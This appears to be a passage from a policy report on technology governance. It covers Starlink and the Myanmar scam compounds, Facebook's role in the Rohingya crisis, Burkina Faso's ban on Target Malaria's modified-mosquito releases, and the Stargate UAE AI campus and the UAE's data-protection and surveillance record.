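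Ruser argues that Thailand should have pursued the businesses and landowners on its own side of the border who supply the compounds and run the crossings. That would be slower than switching off a power line, and some of those people are presumably influential. But Thai police have full authority over them, which they do not have over anyone in Myawaddy. Thailand also depended on the militias to hand over workers. It dealt first with the DKBA, and people whom the Border Guard Force had trafficked waited for months.

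### Sanctions and arrests

Britain sanctioned She Zhijiang and Saw Chit Thu in December 2023. The European Union added Saw Chit Thu and two other people in October 2024, and the United States sanctioned him, his militia and two of his sons in May 2025. Myanmar was already on the international blacklist for money laundering. In September 2025 the United States sanctioned nine more targets connected with Shwe Kokko, where AFP found construction continuing rapidly. Sanctions mainly block access to foreign banks and property, but the gangs can take payment in cryptocurrency.

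Arrests have hurt individuals more than the business. Thai police arrested She in August 2022, and Thailand extradited him to China in November 2025. He denied deliberate wrongdoing and said that China had turned on him after he followed its instructions. His company kept operating under another manager, who told the BBC that the company was a property developer. Thailand did not issue a warrant for Mote Thone, who is on the EU's list, until July 2026.

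Evidence from Shunda Park, a compound that Karen rebels captured in November 2025, has helped American prosecutors build a case against two alleged Chinese ringleaders. According to *Scam centres growing 'exponentially' despite Myanmar crackdown* (Hogan, Fankhauser and Fell, 2026), the FBI sent staff to examine thousands of phones and hard drives with the Thai authorities and to interview former workers. Thai police arrested the two suspects as they tried to travel from Cambodia back into Myanmar. Prosecutors say a worker under one of them took more than $3 million from a single victim. A conviction would punish the people responsible, which demolishing a compound's buildings does not, but prosecutors need someone at the site to preserve the evidence.

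### SpaceX and the Starlink terminals

Starlink replaced the internet connections that Thailand had cut. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* cites data from International Justice Mission, an American anti-trafficking group, which recorded 2,492 Starlink connections at eight large compounds in April 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. AFP photographed nearly 80 dishes on one roof at KK Park, a huge compound south of Myawaddy.

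AFP reports that California prosecutors wrote to SpaceX in July 2024 to warn it about the compounds and got no answer. Maggie Hassan, a US senator, wrote to the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, a year later, and a congressional committee then began an investigation. On 21 October 2025, a day after Myanmar's state media announced a raid on KK Park, a SpaceX executive said the company had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits near suspected compounds.

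In November the US Justice Department created a Scam Center Strike Force and issued warrants to seize Starlink terminals at several compounds. American agents had little prospect of collecting the terminals from rooftops in Karen State. In practice the warrants mattered because they identified which devices SpaceX, a company within reach of American courts, had to switch off.

The shutdown was incomplete. A worker at one compound told Kinetz that three of its Starlink units had stopped working but a fourth still worked. Another compound, Deko Park, was still online. AP gave SpaceX both locations and received no reply. Between early March and the end of May 2026, scammers used Starlink at at least 13 of the 25 or more sites that had appeared since the autumn, according to AP's analysis of International Justice Mission data. The data covered only a sample of devices, so the true number may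 be higher. AP reports that SpaceX took part in another operation with the Strike Force that May and says it is committed to keeping Starlink "a force for good".

SpaceX's later cutoffs may have worked better. Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails* quotes local sources saying that gangs in DKBA areas have switched from Starlink to fibre-optic cable from Myawaddy. If so, the cutoffs have made the compounds depend on a supplier in a town where Myanmar's military could cut the line, assuming it was willing to.

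### The demolitions at KK Park and Shwe Kokko

Myanmar's military began raiding fraud compounds in October 2025, while preparing for elections and under pressure from both China and the United States. It bombed one of them, KK Park, and sent in bulldozers. *妙瓦底电诈园区死灰复燃* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻), reports that in January the authorities announced they had demolished all 635 illegal buildings there. But after the first wave, which the government had called complete, independent analysts counted 31 flattened structures and at least 78 partly damaged ones. Satellite images from 4 December showed most of the compound's buildings wholly or partly intact.

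Most of the workers had gone. The Thai military said that about 1,500 reached Thailand through official channels, out of a workforce in the tens of thousands. One Filipina told Kinetz that her company had moved dozens of staff and their computers to Huanya, a nearby compound, to restart a gold investment fraud aimed at older American men. Survivors told Myanmar Witness that bosses knew about raids in advance. An investigator quoted by Hogan and colleagues said that KK Park was still operating in 2026.

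The military counted 322 illegal buildings at Shwe Kokko but chose only 77 for demolition. It carried out the work between May and July 2026 with help from the militia that protects the place. Myanmar Witness compared the official maps and pictures with other footage. It could not confirm ten of the reported demolitions, found eleven that the authorities had not announced, and identified AI-edited images. Burma News International's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings* quotes a resident who said the crews had chosen empty riverside buildings that the gangs had abandoned long before.

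The military says it has a "zero tolerance" policy and collected the evidence properly. Some of the destruction was real and cost the gangs money. But the military mostly arrested foreigners in low and middle positions, and it crushed computers that might have identified their bosses. In July 2026, parliament passed an anti-scam law with the death penalty for some offences. The campaign group Human Rights Myanmar objects that the law expands surveillance and censorship, so it may affect ordinary internet users more than the syndicates.

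### Did the compounds shrink, move or grow?

The fraud compounds clearly grew until the autumn of 2025. Ruser found from satellite images that those along the Thai border had expanded by an average of 13.5 acres a month since the coup, more than doubling in number and area.

The strongest evidence since then is about the movement of scam operations. International Justice Mission identified 25 sites, which WIRED describes as newly built or significantly expanded and AP describes as all new. Antipov (2026), in *Как из пустого поля за несколько месяцев вырастает мошеннический комплекс*, a Russian summary of the findings, adds that one especially fast-growing site gained about 24 buildings between January and April 2026. Campaigners flew drones over nine emptied compounds and found people in them again. Satellite images of Thitkate show open ground in June and a cluster of buildings in August,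 according to 红星新闻. Burma News International's *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* reports that other gangs began moving south in mid-July after the military warned the DKBA.

It is less certain that the industry as a whole is larger than before the raids. Ruser told Hogan and colleagues that the compounds were growing on "an exponential curve", based on images from each spring between 2020 and 2026. But even if all 25 sites had added 24 buildings each, the total would be about 600, slightly fewer than the military says it demolished at KK Park. Satellite images also don't show how many people work in the compounds. In June 2026 a rights group said that more than 5,300 people were still stuck in centres near the Thai border, according to Memphis Sun's *Over 5,000 people trapped in scam centers near Thailand-Myanmar border*. That is far below the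 earlier estimates, but the group probably counted only the people it could trace.

Some of the business may have left Myanmar. Workers from KK Park spoke of colleagues and bosses going to Cambodia, where Amnesty International counted 86 compounds in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier (The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026)). Cambodia already had its own gangs, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from Myanmar. But demand for workers in Myanmar remains high. 红星新闻 reports more than 9,300 job adverts from the revived compounds, about 84 percent for work aimed at Americans.

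### The other people who use Starlink

SpaceX could disconnect the compounds by switching off Starlink throughout Myanmar, but that would also cut off many people who have no other connection. The military has shut down the internet in large areas since the coup. The Stimson Center cites a local monitoring group's finding that 80 of the country's 330 townships lack conventional internet access. Doctors, aid workers, journalists and resistance fighters use satellite dishes there.

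Human Rights Myanmar's *U.S. Congress Starlink investigation threatens internet access in Myanmar* argues that a general ban would hurt these people much more than the gangs. A syndicate with billions of dollars can move or pay another satellite company, while a village clinic cannot. The group says the military wants Starlink to withdraw, so it encourages the idea that every dish is meant for a scam centre. The group also suspects that widespread outages in October 2025 were an early result of pressure from Congress.

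Human Rights Myanmar disputes the claim that Starlink is one of the country's biggest internet providers, saying it relies on misleading data. AFP reported that Starlink topped a regional internet registry's ranking for Myanmar every day from early July to 1 October 2025. A national ranking does not measure what share of the traffic comes from compounds. The case against a general ban also does not depend on Starlink's rank, because Starlink can be the only connection in a war zone without being the largest provider in the country.

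Disconnecting a compound also makes it harder for the people inside to get help. Workers have used phones and email to send rescuers their location. A man at Deko Park, whose legs were bruised from a beating, sent messages almost daily to a woman who was trying to get him out. This is a reason to tell rescue groups before a cutoff, but it hardly justifies leaving the gangs connected.

### Telling users apart

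The most promising method is to block dishes by location. Starlink needs to know roughly where a dish is to serve it, and the shutdown of October 2025 showed that SpaceX can disable dishes in particular places. The Stimson Center proposes that the company work regularly with police, the UN and groups that already map the compounds. SpaceX would need staff to check the lists of compound locations and restore service to villagers it had cut off by mistake. The lists would also go out of date quickly. Jason Tower, an expert on organised crime, told Hogan and colleagues that some gangs now work from temporary jungle camps, which they can take down as soon as the authorities approach.

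The Stimson Center also suggests identity checks on customers and software that detects unusual use. Identity checks are riskier in Myanmar than in most countries, because a leaked customer list could lead the military to its opponents. They would also miss dishes that change hands after the sale. Unusual traffic is a useful clue, but a dish that serves a crowded clinic or a camp for displaced people might look suspicious too, so someone should review each case before disconnecting the dish.

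There is no public estimate of what all this would cost, but security analysts told AP it would take significant investment. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State University, said companies had little reason to pay because "right now the cost of facilitating scamming is zero". Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore have begun to require companies to do more against scams or face financial penalties, while the United States mostly asks for voluntary help.

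The United States could do more as SpaceX's home state. The Outer Space Treaty, which gave West Germany a vague duty to supervise OTRAG, requires the United States to authorise and supervise SpaceX's satellites. The Stimson Center recommends stricter licences for satellite internet providers. A licence could require SpaceX to act on credible reports within a set time, publish what it disconnects and hear appeals. A farmer in Karen State who loses service has no regulator to complain to. American officials answer to American fraud victims, who want the compounds offline, but not to people in Myanmar who need the same network.

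### What the armed groups have done

The KNU has done more than anyone else in the area to close a compound and preserve the evidence. On 21 November 2025 its fighters stormed Shunda Park, in territory held by a pro-military militia, and found about 3,000 people working there. The KNU gave the Thai authorities 604 phones, along with computers and bank cards. Tower thinks it is the only group in the area with the political will to act. Ruser recommends that foreign governments work with the resistance, citing the compounds that armed groups closed in the north.

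The KNU's record is mixed. Some of its officials have been accused in reports of leasing land to KK Park and Huanya. The KNU promised in May 2023 to investigate, but later said only that the matter was under review. Myanmar Witness links one compound to the KNU's armed wing. Capturing Shunda Park hurt a military rival as well as a criminal business, so it does not prove that the KNU would close a compound that paid rent to its own commanders. Foreign governments could test whether it would by making their support depend on the result of the investigation into the leases.

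The National Unity Government could write rules for compounds or satellite dishes, but it has no police on this part of the border to enforce them. There is little public evidence that it has regulated either. It could help most by claiming to speak for Myanmar when a foreign court needs a government's cooperation, though states that deal with the military might not accept the claim.

### Facebook and the Rohingya

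Before SpaceX, another American company, Facebook, decided what people in Myanmar could do online. As cheap mobile phones spread in the mid-2010s, Facebook became many people's main source of news. Soldiers and nationalists used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In August 2017 the army began attacks that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Local groups had warned Facebook about the posts for years, but it had very few staff who could read Burmese.

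In March 2018 the head of a UN investigation said social media had played a "determining role" in the violence. That August, Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing. It later admitted it had not done enough and hired about 100 Burmese speakers to review posts. After the coup the military blocked Facebook, and the company banned the military from its platforms.

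Facebook had become Myanmar's most powerful regulator of speech, though the country's people had given it no such authority. It banned a general whom no court in Myanmar would prosecute, but only after the violence, and the Rohingya had no say in its rules. Refugees sued its parent company, Meta, in California in 2021 for more than $150 billion. Meta now polices fraud in Myanmar as well. In December 2025 it said it had removed 2,000 Facebook accounts used by scammers there, although recruiters for the compounds still advertise on the site.

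## Genetically modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

Burkina Faso had several working regulators for genetically modified organisms, unlike Myanmar's border districts, which had none for satellite dishes. In July 2025 the regulators allowed Target Malaria, a foreign-funded project, to release modified mosquitoes in a village in the west of the country. The project released them on 11 August. Police sealed its laboratory a week later, and the military government shut the project down on 22 August.

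Target Malaria is a consortium of African, European and North American institutions led by Imperial College London. It hopes eventually to control malaria with a gene drive, but it has never released mosquitoes that carry one. Much of the dispute in Burkina Faso was therefore about a technology still in the laboratory.

### How a gene drive spreads

A mosquito has two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and passes one at random to each offspring. If scientists add a new gene to one copy, about half the offspring inherit it. Unless the gene helps mosquitoes survive or breed, it stays roughly as rare as it was at the start.

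A gene drive raises those odds. It contains instructions for an enzyme that cuts the partner chromosome at the matching spot in the cells that make eggs and sperm. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and the process repeats in them.

Suppose that a share *q* of all copies of a gene carry the drive, that mosquitoes mate at random, and that the drive doesn't harm its carriers. Let *d* be the chance that a mosquito with one drive copy and one ordinary copy passes on the drive. In the next generation, the share of drive copies is *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)*d*. The first term comes from mosquitoes with two drive copies, and the second from those with one. Under ordinary inheritance, *d* is one half, so the share stays at *q*. For a perfect drive, *d* is 1. The table starts with *q* at 1 percent.

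| Generation | Ordinary gene | Drive that 95% of offspring inherit | Perfect drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 12% | 15% |
| 6 | 1% | 37% | 47% |
| 8 | 1% | 80% | 92% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A mosquito generation takes a few weeks in warm weather, so ten generations could pass within about a year. A real drive would probably spread more slowly, because dry seasons shrink and separate mosquito populations and some mosquitoes have DNA that the scissors cannot cut. The drive may also be designed to harm its carriers. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* explains that some drives are meant to make mosquito populations collapse, while others are meant to leave the insects alive but unable to transmit the parasite. Small releases have quickly reduced mosquito populations in cages and large indoor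 enclosures.

By the same arithmetic, a few carriers blown into the next country could start the process again there, so borders would not contain a drive. Researchers who hung sticky panels from balloons in Mali caught malaria mosquitoes more than 100 metres above the ground, where the wind can carry them a long way overnight. Bobo-Dioulasso, where Target Malaria had its Burkinabè laboratory, is closer to Mali and Côte d'Ivoire than to Burkina Faso's capital. Third World Network, a campaign group critical of the technology, calls movement across borders "a near inevitability" and points out that nobody could take back a drive that went wrong.

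### What the project released

Africa's first release of genetically modified mosquitoes took place on 1 July 2019 in the village of Bana. Yao, who led the fieldwork, describes it in *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. The team released 14,850 males, which do not bite. About 6,400 were modified to be sterile, and the rest were unmodified siblings for comparison. Over 20 days the team recaptured 527, mostly by sweeping nets through mating swarms. The modified males died sooner and flew less far than their siblings. The team sampled monthly for another seven months and found no modified mosquitoes, as it had expected, because sterile males leave no offspring. The release was not meant to reduce malaria.

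Yao's team estimated that Bana had 28,000 to 37,000 wild males at the time. If there were as many females, about 600 to 750 males with two copies of a gene drive would have been enough to make up the 1 percent in the table. The team released roughly ten times as many modified males, but these were sterile and left no trace.

On 11 August 2025, the project released about 16,000 fertile male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan, modified to have almost exclusively male offspring (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). Only females bite and lay eggs, so a population with few females should shrink. But each offspring has only the ordinary one-in-two chance of inheriting the modification, so it cannot spread by itself and should die out. A similar gene on the Y chromosome, which every son inherits, could spread by itself,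 which would make it a gene drive. The 2025 strain could not spread in the way that most worried opponents, but they had reason to see it as a step towards a gene drive.

### Who had to agree

Three national bodies approved the 2025 release. According to Target Malaria, the National Biosafety Agency authorised it on 11 July. The Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Innovation, which later ended the project, supervises that agency. On 15 July the National Environmental Assessment Agency, which belongs to the environment ministry, gave a favourable opinion after reviewing an independent study of the likely environmental and social effects. The Ethics Committee for Health Research also approved the plan.

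The project also sought the villages' agreement, and Target Malaria decided early on that the communities should design the procedure for giving it. After discussing principles such as openness to different views, they chose to set up a reference group to represent the whole community, consult it and report the decision to the project. The group could presumably refuse on behalf of the village, but a single household could not opt out, because mosquitoes fly from house to house. People in nearby villages had even less say. This may be acceptable for sterile males that fly a short distance and die within weeks. It would not work for a gene drive that could spread to Mali, because a group in Souroukoudingan has no right to agree on that country's behalf.

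Foreign funders also had a veto. *Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub* (Adegoke, 2025) reports that most of the $173 million Target Malaria has received since 2005 came from the Gates Foundation. Open Philanthropy, another American funder, also provides core support. A funder can decline to pay for a strain or a trial before any agency in Africa receives an application, and it can make the next grant depend on safety tests or an ethics review. Scientists who need that grant have a strong reason to comply, perhaps stronger than fear of an inspector from an agency with few staff. But a foundation that has spent heavily on a technology wants it to succeed, and villagers in Burkina Faso cannot replace its trustees or appeal against its decisions.

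Think Global Health proposes separating these roles. Developers would supply the mosquitoes and the safety data, while independent African-led groups would run the trials with permission from national authorities. Developers and funders would not own the evidence or lead the public discussion of the risks. This would address the conflict of interest, but the independent groups would need funding, and few African health ministries have much money to spare.

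### Treaties and guidance

The main international agreement is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which 173 states and the European Union have joined. It belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty on protecting nature. Under the protocol, an exporter needs the importing country's consent before first shipping a modified organism for release there. Shipments to a contained laboratory are exempt from this requirement, but the importing country's own rules apply to them. The consent requirement doesn't cover mosquitoes that fly across a border. The protocol requires governments to warn their neighbours if released organisms may cross a border and do significant harm, but it gives the neighbours no veto.

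At the convention's 2018 conference, campaigners asked for a moratorium on releasing gene drives but did not get one. According to Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction*, governments instead called on each other to take a precautionary approach and to consider releases, even experimental ones, only under certain conditions. One condition is that, where appropriate, somebody has "sought or obtained" the consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities. Jim Thomas of the campaign group ETC said the decision returned power to those communities. That seems too generous, because a government could argue that it only had to ask for their consent.

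The conditions did not cover the releases in Burkina Faso, which involved no gene drive, and the decision is not binding in any case. The World Health Organization (WHO) has published guidance on testing modified mosquitoes in stages, from cages to small releases and then larger trials, but it cannot stop a government from skipping a stage. The African Union's development agency has also issued guidance on risk analysis.

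Moloo (2018) writes that Target Malaria employees, whose work these rules would govern, sat on the official negotiating teams of at least two African countries and resisted limits they considered excessive. Small delegations need people who understand the science, and those people often work for the projects being regulated. But a government that relies on a developer's staff for advice will struggle to see where its interests differ from the developer's.

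### The raid and the ban

Ibrahim Traoré, a young army officer, took power in September 2022 in that year's second coup. Armed Islamist groups hold or contest large parts of the country, but his government controlled the area around Bobo-Dioulasso. The government has not held an election, and it abolished the election commission in July 2025, the month its agencies approved the mosquito release. Human Rights Watch has documented how the government conscripts critics and sends them to the front. It has also broken with France, the former colonial ruler, and moved closer to Russia, and it has revoked the licences of many foreign organisations.

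On 18 August 2025, judicial police arrived at the Research Institute in Health Sciences, the state institute in Bobo-Dioulasso that ran Target Malaria's work in the country. According to minutes of a later meeting between the researchers and the science minister, quoted by Kupferschmidt, police treated the scientists "like criminals" and sealed their offices and laboratories. The police searched everyone and their vehicles for mosquitoes. The same day, the authorities told the team to suspend its work.

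Four days later the research ministry announced that it had ended all the project's activities in the country. According to APA News, the ministry said that all remaining samples would be destroyed under a set protocol, and it correctly described the released mosquitoes as males without a gene drive. The scientists killed the insects in their laboratory, and a government team sprayed insecticide in Souroukoudingan to kill those already released. The ministry's own agency had authorised the release six weeks earlier.

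The statement did not explain the decision, according to Adegoke. A summary of the report in the journal Science says the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research (Kupferschmidt). Neither reason amounts to a breach of the permits, and Target Malaria says it complied with them.

### The researchers' case

Researchers blame the ban partly on disinformation. Posts on social media accused Target Malaria of turning mosquitoes into weapons that spread disease or sterilise people. Mark Duerksen, who works at a research centre funded by the US Department of Defense, told Kupferschmidt that such claims fit a pattern of campaigns in the region that are often linked to Russian networks. T-invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) goes further, blaming Russia in its subtitle for the project's failure.

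The false claims did circulate. National Daily's *Burkina Faso halts Bill Gates-backed genetically modified mosquito program* reports that Egountchi Behanzin, a French-Togolese activist known for pro-Russian commentary, celebrated the ban and said that Bill Gates and the US Army had paid for the project. The claim about the army distorts a real connection. In 2017 The Guardian reported that Andrea Crisanti, a scientist who worked with Target Malaria, had a $2.5 million contract from an American military research agency to find ways of disabling gene drives. But a pattern of Russian campaigns does not show that one of them caused the ban. Local organisations had opposed the project for years, and the government was already closing foreign organisations, so it may not have needed much persuading.

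The researchers also point to the harm malaria does. Target Malaria cites WHO estimates of 8.1 million cases and more than 16,000 deaths in Burkina Faso in 2023. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides, and a gene drive could protect people who have no bednet or clinic. Fredros Okumu, a mosquito biologist who works in Tanzania and Scotland, called the ban "a real blow" to hopes for the technology. Mark Benedict, who used to work for the project, said that Burkina Faso had been its most developed partnership and that field sites would now be much harder to find.

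The ban probably caused few deaths directly, because neither released strain could have controlled malaria. But it delays finding out whether a gene drive works, and if one does, that delay could lead to many deaths. Meanwhile, existing methods have done well. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026), an article by the charity Malaria Consortium, says that reported cases fell by 32 percent between 2024 and 2025, to about 7.3 million, and reported deaths from around 3,500 to just under 2,000. (The WHO's figure for deaths is much higher because it includes an estimate of unreported deaths.) In August 2026 the government started a national campaign to clear gutters and destroy mosquito breeding pools, according to Kambou (2026), in *Lutte contre le paludisme*. Opponents of gene drives can fairly cite the recent fall in deaths, but one good year does not show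 that current methods will keep working.

### The critics' case

The main Burkinabè opponent is a coalition of groups, including organic farmers and defenders of traditional seeds. One of its members, Ali Tapsoba, complained that the eggs came from London and Italy and that the modified mosquitoes would later receive a gene drive. The coalition told APA News that a drive could wipe out a species, with unknown and perhaps irreversible effects on health and nature. When the government ended the project, the Coalition for Monitoring Biotechnology Activities (2025) welcomed this as a defence of the country's "scientific and health sovereignty". It called malaria a national tragedy and asked for more work on proven methods.

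Even without the story about sterilisation, people may reasonably object when an institution in London and a foundation in Seattle choose which technology Africans will test, even if the test is safe. Target Malaria answers that African scientists are central to the work. Its team in Burkina Faso had about 45 people under a Burkinabè professor, Abdoulaye Diabaté. This is a good answer to the charge that foreigners used the country merely as a test site, but it does not change who funds the project.

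Critics also dispute the villages' consent. Before the first release, Moloo wrote that it was far from clear the project had obtained anything close to free, prior and informed consent, although it had published videos of local supporters. The African Centre for Biodiversity, a South African group that republished the coalition's statement, alleges that the project used intimidation and false promises, divided communities and silenced people. It also says the regulators lacked staff, experience and transparency. In that statement the group names no villager and describes no incident, so its charges are hard to weigh against the account of the project, which has an equal stake in the dispute. An independent body could have settled much of this by privately interviewing people in Bana and Souroukoudingan.

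### Can a junta's ban be legitimate?

If most Burkinabè opposed the project, the ban may have had empirical legitimacy, meaning that people accepted it as rightful, even though they had not elected the government that imposed it. But nobody has shown that most did. The government cited a lack of public support, but an activist campaign is weak evidence of what 23 million people think. Those who favoured the research also had little reason to speak up after police searched its scientists.

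The risks of a gene drive might justify the ban, though popularity alone would not. A later government could lift a ban but could not undo the release of a gene drive, so even rulers with a poor claim to power may be right to refuse one on behalf of people who have had no chance to decide. That argument is much weaker for a strain that should die out by itself and that the village had apparently accepted. It could justify forbidding the next stage, but it hardly justifies spraying Souroukoudingan.

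The procedure is even harder to defend. The ministry sent police first and gave the public no reasons, when it could have suspended the permit, explained its concerns, heard from the scientists and the villagers, and published its reasons. Opponents of the project have reason to worry too, because a ministry that can cancel its agency's decision without explanation can also order the agency to approve something.

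If the coup left the ministry with no right to ban the release, it also left the biosafety agency with no right to allow it. Target Malaria had relied on the junta's permits, so it could hardly deny the junta's authority afterwards. It said that it respected the decision and the sovereignty of every government it worked with.

Still, the approvals were somewhat better founded than the ban. The agencies decided after an environmental study and an ethics review, and they issued dated decisions that opponents could examine and dispute. The procedure also predated the junta. The biosafety agency had authorised the 2019 release under Roch Kaboré, an elected president, so its 2025 approval was probably not just a favour to the new rulers. Its staff could judge the science under either government, but under Traoré a minister could override them, and the public had no way to remove that minister.

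The villages' agreement was the only approval that did not come from the state. If the project obtained it fairly, the people most exposed to the mosquitoes had more say in it than in any other decision. But the government overrode the agreement, and it is not known to have consulted the villagers.

### The project and the rules in 2026

Target Malaria is not known to have resumed its work in Burkina Faso. The ban also disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda who were developing their own modified mosquitoes (Nakkazi 2025, *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research*). As of August 2026, the Ugandan team was still working with strains that carry no gene drive and had no release planned, according to Think Global Health. Nobody had yet released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa.

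Some other governments remain open to genetically modified mosquitoes. In Tanzania, scientists working with Imperial College have developed mosquitoes that block malaria parasites and could carry a gene drive, and have tested them in containment. Equatorial Guinea has formed a partnership with a University of California programme and is considering gene drives as part of its malaria strategy. Its president has ruled since a coup in 1979, so approval there may raise the same question about who is entitled to give it.

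International rules have moved slowly. In 2024 the parties to the Cartagena Protocol adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) from the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a group that supports the research, called the outcome a turning point. In October 2025 a small minority of countries blocked progress on further risk guidance, according to *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* (Lim, 2025). In April 2026 the treaty's secretariat asked for reports on how useful the gene-drive guidance had been (Convention on Biological Diversity, *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*).

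Governments met in Nairobi in the summer of 2026 to discuss synthetic biology, the wider field that includes gene drives. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, write that Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania wanted a new expert group to develop a method for assessing benefits and harms. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed it, and Panama called such groups a poor use of resources. Sirinathsinghji and Lim write for Third World Network, which favours stricter assessment. In *CBD SBSTTA-28*, Target Malaria, which is on the other side of the debate, emphasises delegates' support for judging each case on the science.

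The talks moved to Yerevan in October, where the parties adopted decisions on risk assessment and on synthetic biology (Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026)). According to a headline in Third World Network's *TWN Info Service on Biodiversity and Traditional Knowledge* (2026), the next guidance will cover genetically modified fish.

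## American AI chips in the United Arab Emirates

The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) controls its whole territory and can afford almost any technology, but no company there makes the chips that train and run advanced AI models. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of them. The United States, as the supplier state, can therefore decide who in the UAE gets them and on what terms. From 2023 it approved large sales one at a time, but in July 2026 it let the Emirati government and a short list of companies buy chips without asking for permission.

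### The campus and the Iran war

In May 2025, President Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a joint AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would cover 10 square miles and have a capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than any other AI campus outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres, close enough for a fast connection. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

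G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. The first part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. G42 is paying for the buildings, while OpenAI and the American software company Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page that tracks the site through satellite images and company statements. Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will be running around January 2028, with as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, the chips that dominated AI training in 2023.

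Builders began clearing land in June 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were originally due by the end of 2026. By December 2025, completion was expected by the third quarter of 2026, according to *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025), but that date slipped. In December 2026, a G42 subsidiary announced that it had completed the two buildings and was about to start commissioning them (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

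The rest of the campus may differ considerably from the original plan. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. A month later its armed forces published a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of the site, which is near an air base that houses American troops. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from September, cites sources who expect the UAE to finish the first phase on the original site and spread the rest around the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

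Dispersing the computers would make them harder to bomb, but also harder for outsiders to monitor. Analysts can count the buildings on a desert campus in satellite images, but a government would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors into a mountain hall that holds military data.

The war may also limit the project more than any regulator has. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the investment would together probably make a data centre less profitable in the UAE than in the United States.

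### How the country is ruled

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each under a hereditary ruler. The seven rulers choose the president, who has always been the ruler of Abu Dhabi. A Federal National Council of 40 members can question ministers and suggest changes to bills, but it can't block a law or dismiss anyone. The rulers appoint half its members. Citizens whom the rulers have put on an electoral list, nearly 400,000 people in 2023, choose the other half. Political parties are illegal.

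Nearly nine in ten residents are not citizens. They cannot vote even for the advisory council, most need an employer or another sponsor to stay, and the government can deport those who criticise it. Citizens who organise against the government risk prison. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court gave 43 people life sentences after a mass trial. The government said they had set up a terrorist organisation. Human rights groups said most were peaceful critics who had already served long sentences for much the same conduct.

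The rulers base their claim to govern on tradition and results. They point to safe streets, high incomes and good public services, and to the custom of hearing citizens' requests in person at open gatherings. Young people surveyed across the Arab world have repeatedly named the UAE as the country where they would most like to live. The government may well have a good deal of empirical legitimacy, particularly among citizens, who receive free schooling and health care, but nobody can measure it reliably in a country that jails critics. Moving to Dubai for the wages also doesn't mean that a worker from Kerala has accepted the rulers' right to read their messages.

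### Domestic rules on data and AI

The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. Since then it has relied mainly on strategies and voluntary principles, such as a 2024 charter that endorses privacy, transparency and human oversight but sets no penalties.

A UAE federal data protection law took effect in January 2022. It gives people the right to see, correct and delete personal data that companies hold about them. It exempts government data, government bodies that handle personal data, and data held by the security services and courts. Financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have stricter laws and their own data protection commissioners. Since 2023, Dubai's zone has also had rules for AI systems that use personal data. The zones' rules apply to companies registered there, but not to the police.

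The exemptions matter because the state has a record of surveillance. Abu Dhabi has linked thousands of cameras in a system called Falcon Eye since 2016. That year somebody sent the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor links that would have installed spyware on his phone. Researchers in Toronto traced the software to an Israeli company that sells only to governments, and suspected the UAE was behind the attack. Mansoor has been in prison since 2017. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials considered ToTok, a popular messaging app, an Emirati spying tool. Its makers denied this. Company records linked the app to G42.

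Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs the council that oversees AI policy in Abu Dhabi. Any domestic limit on G42, or on what the security services do with its computers, would therefore have to come from him, his brother or officials who answer to them.

### Chip licences and the Microsoft agreement

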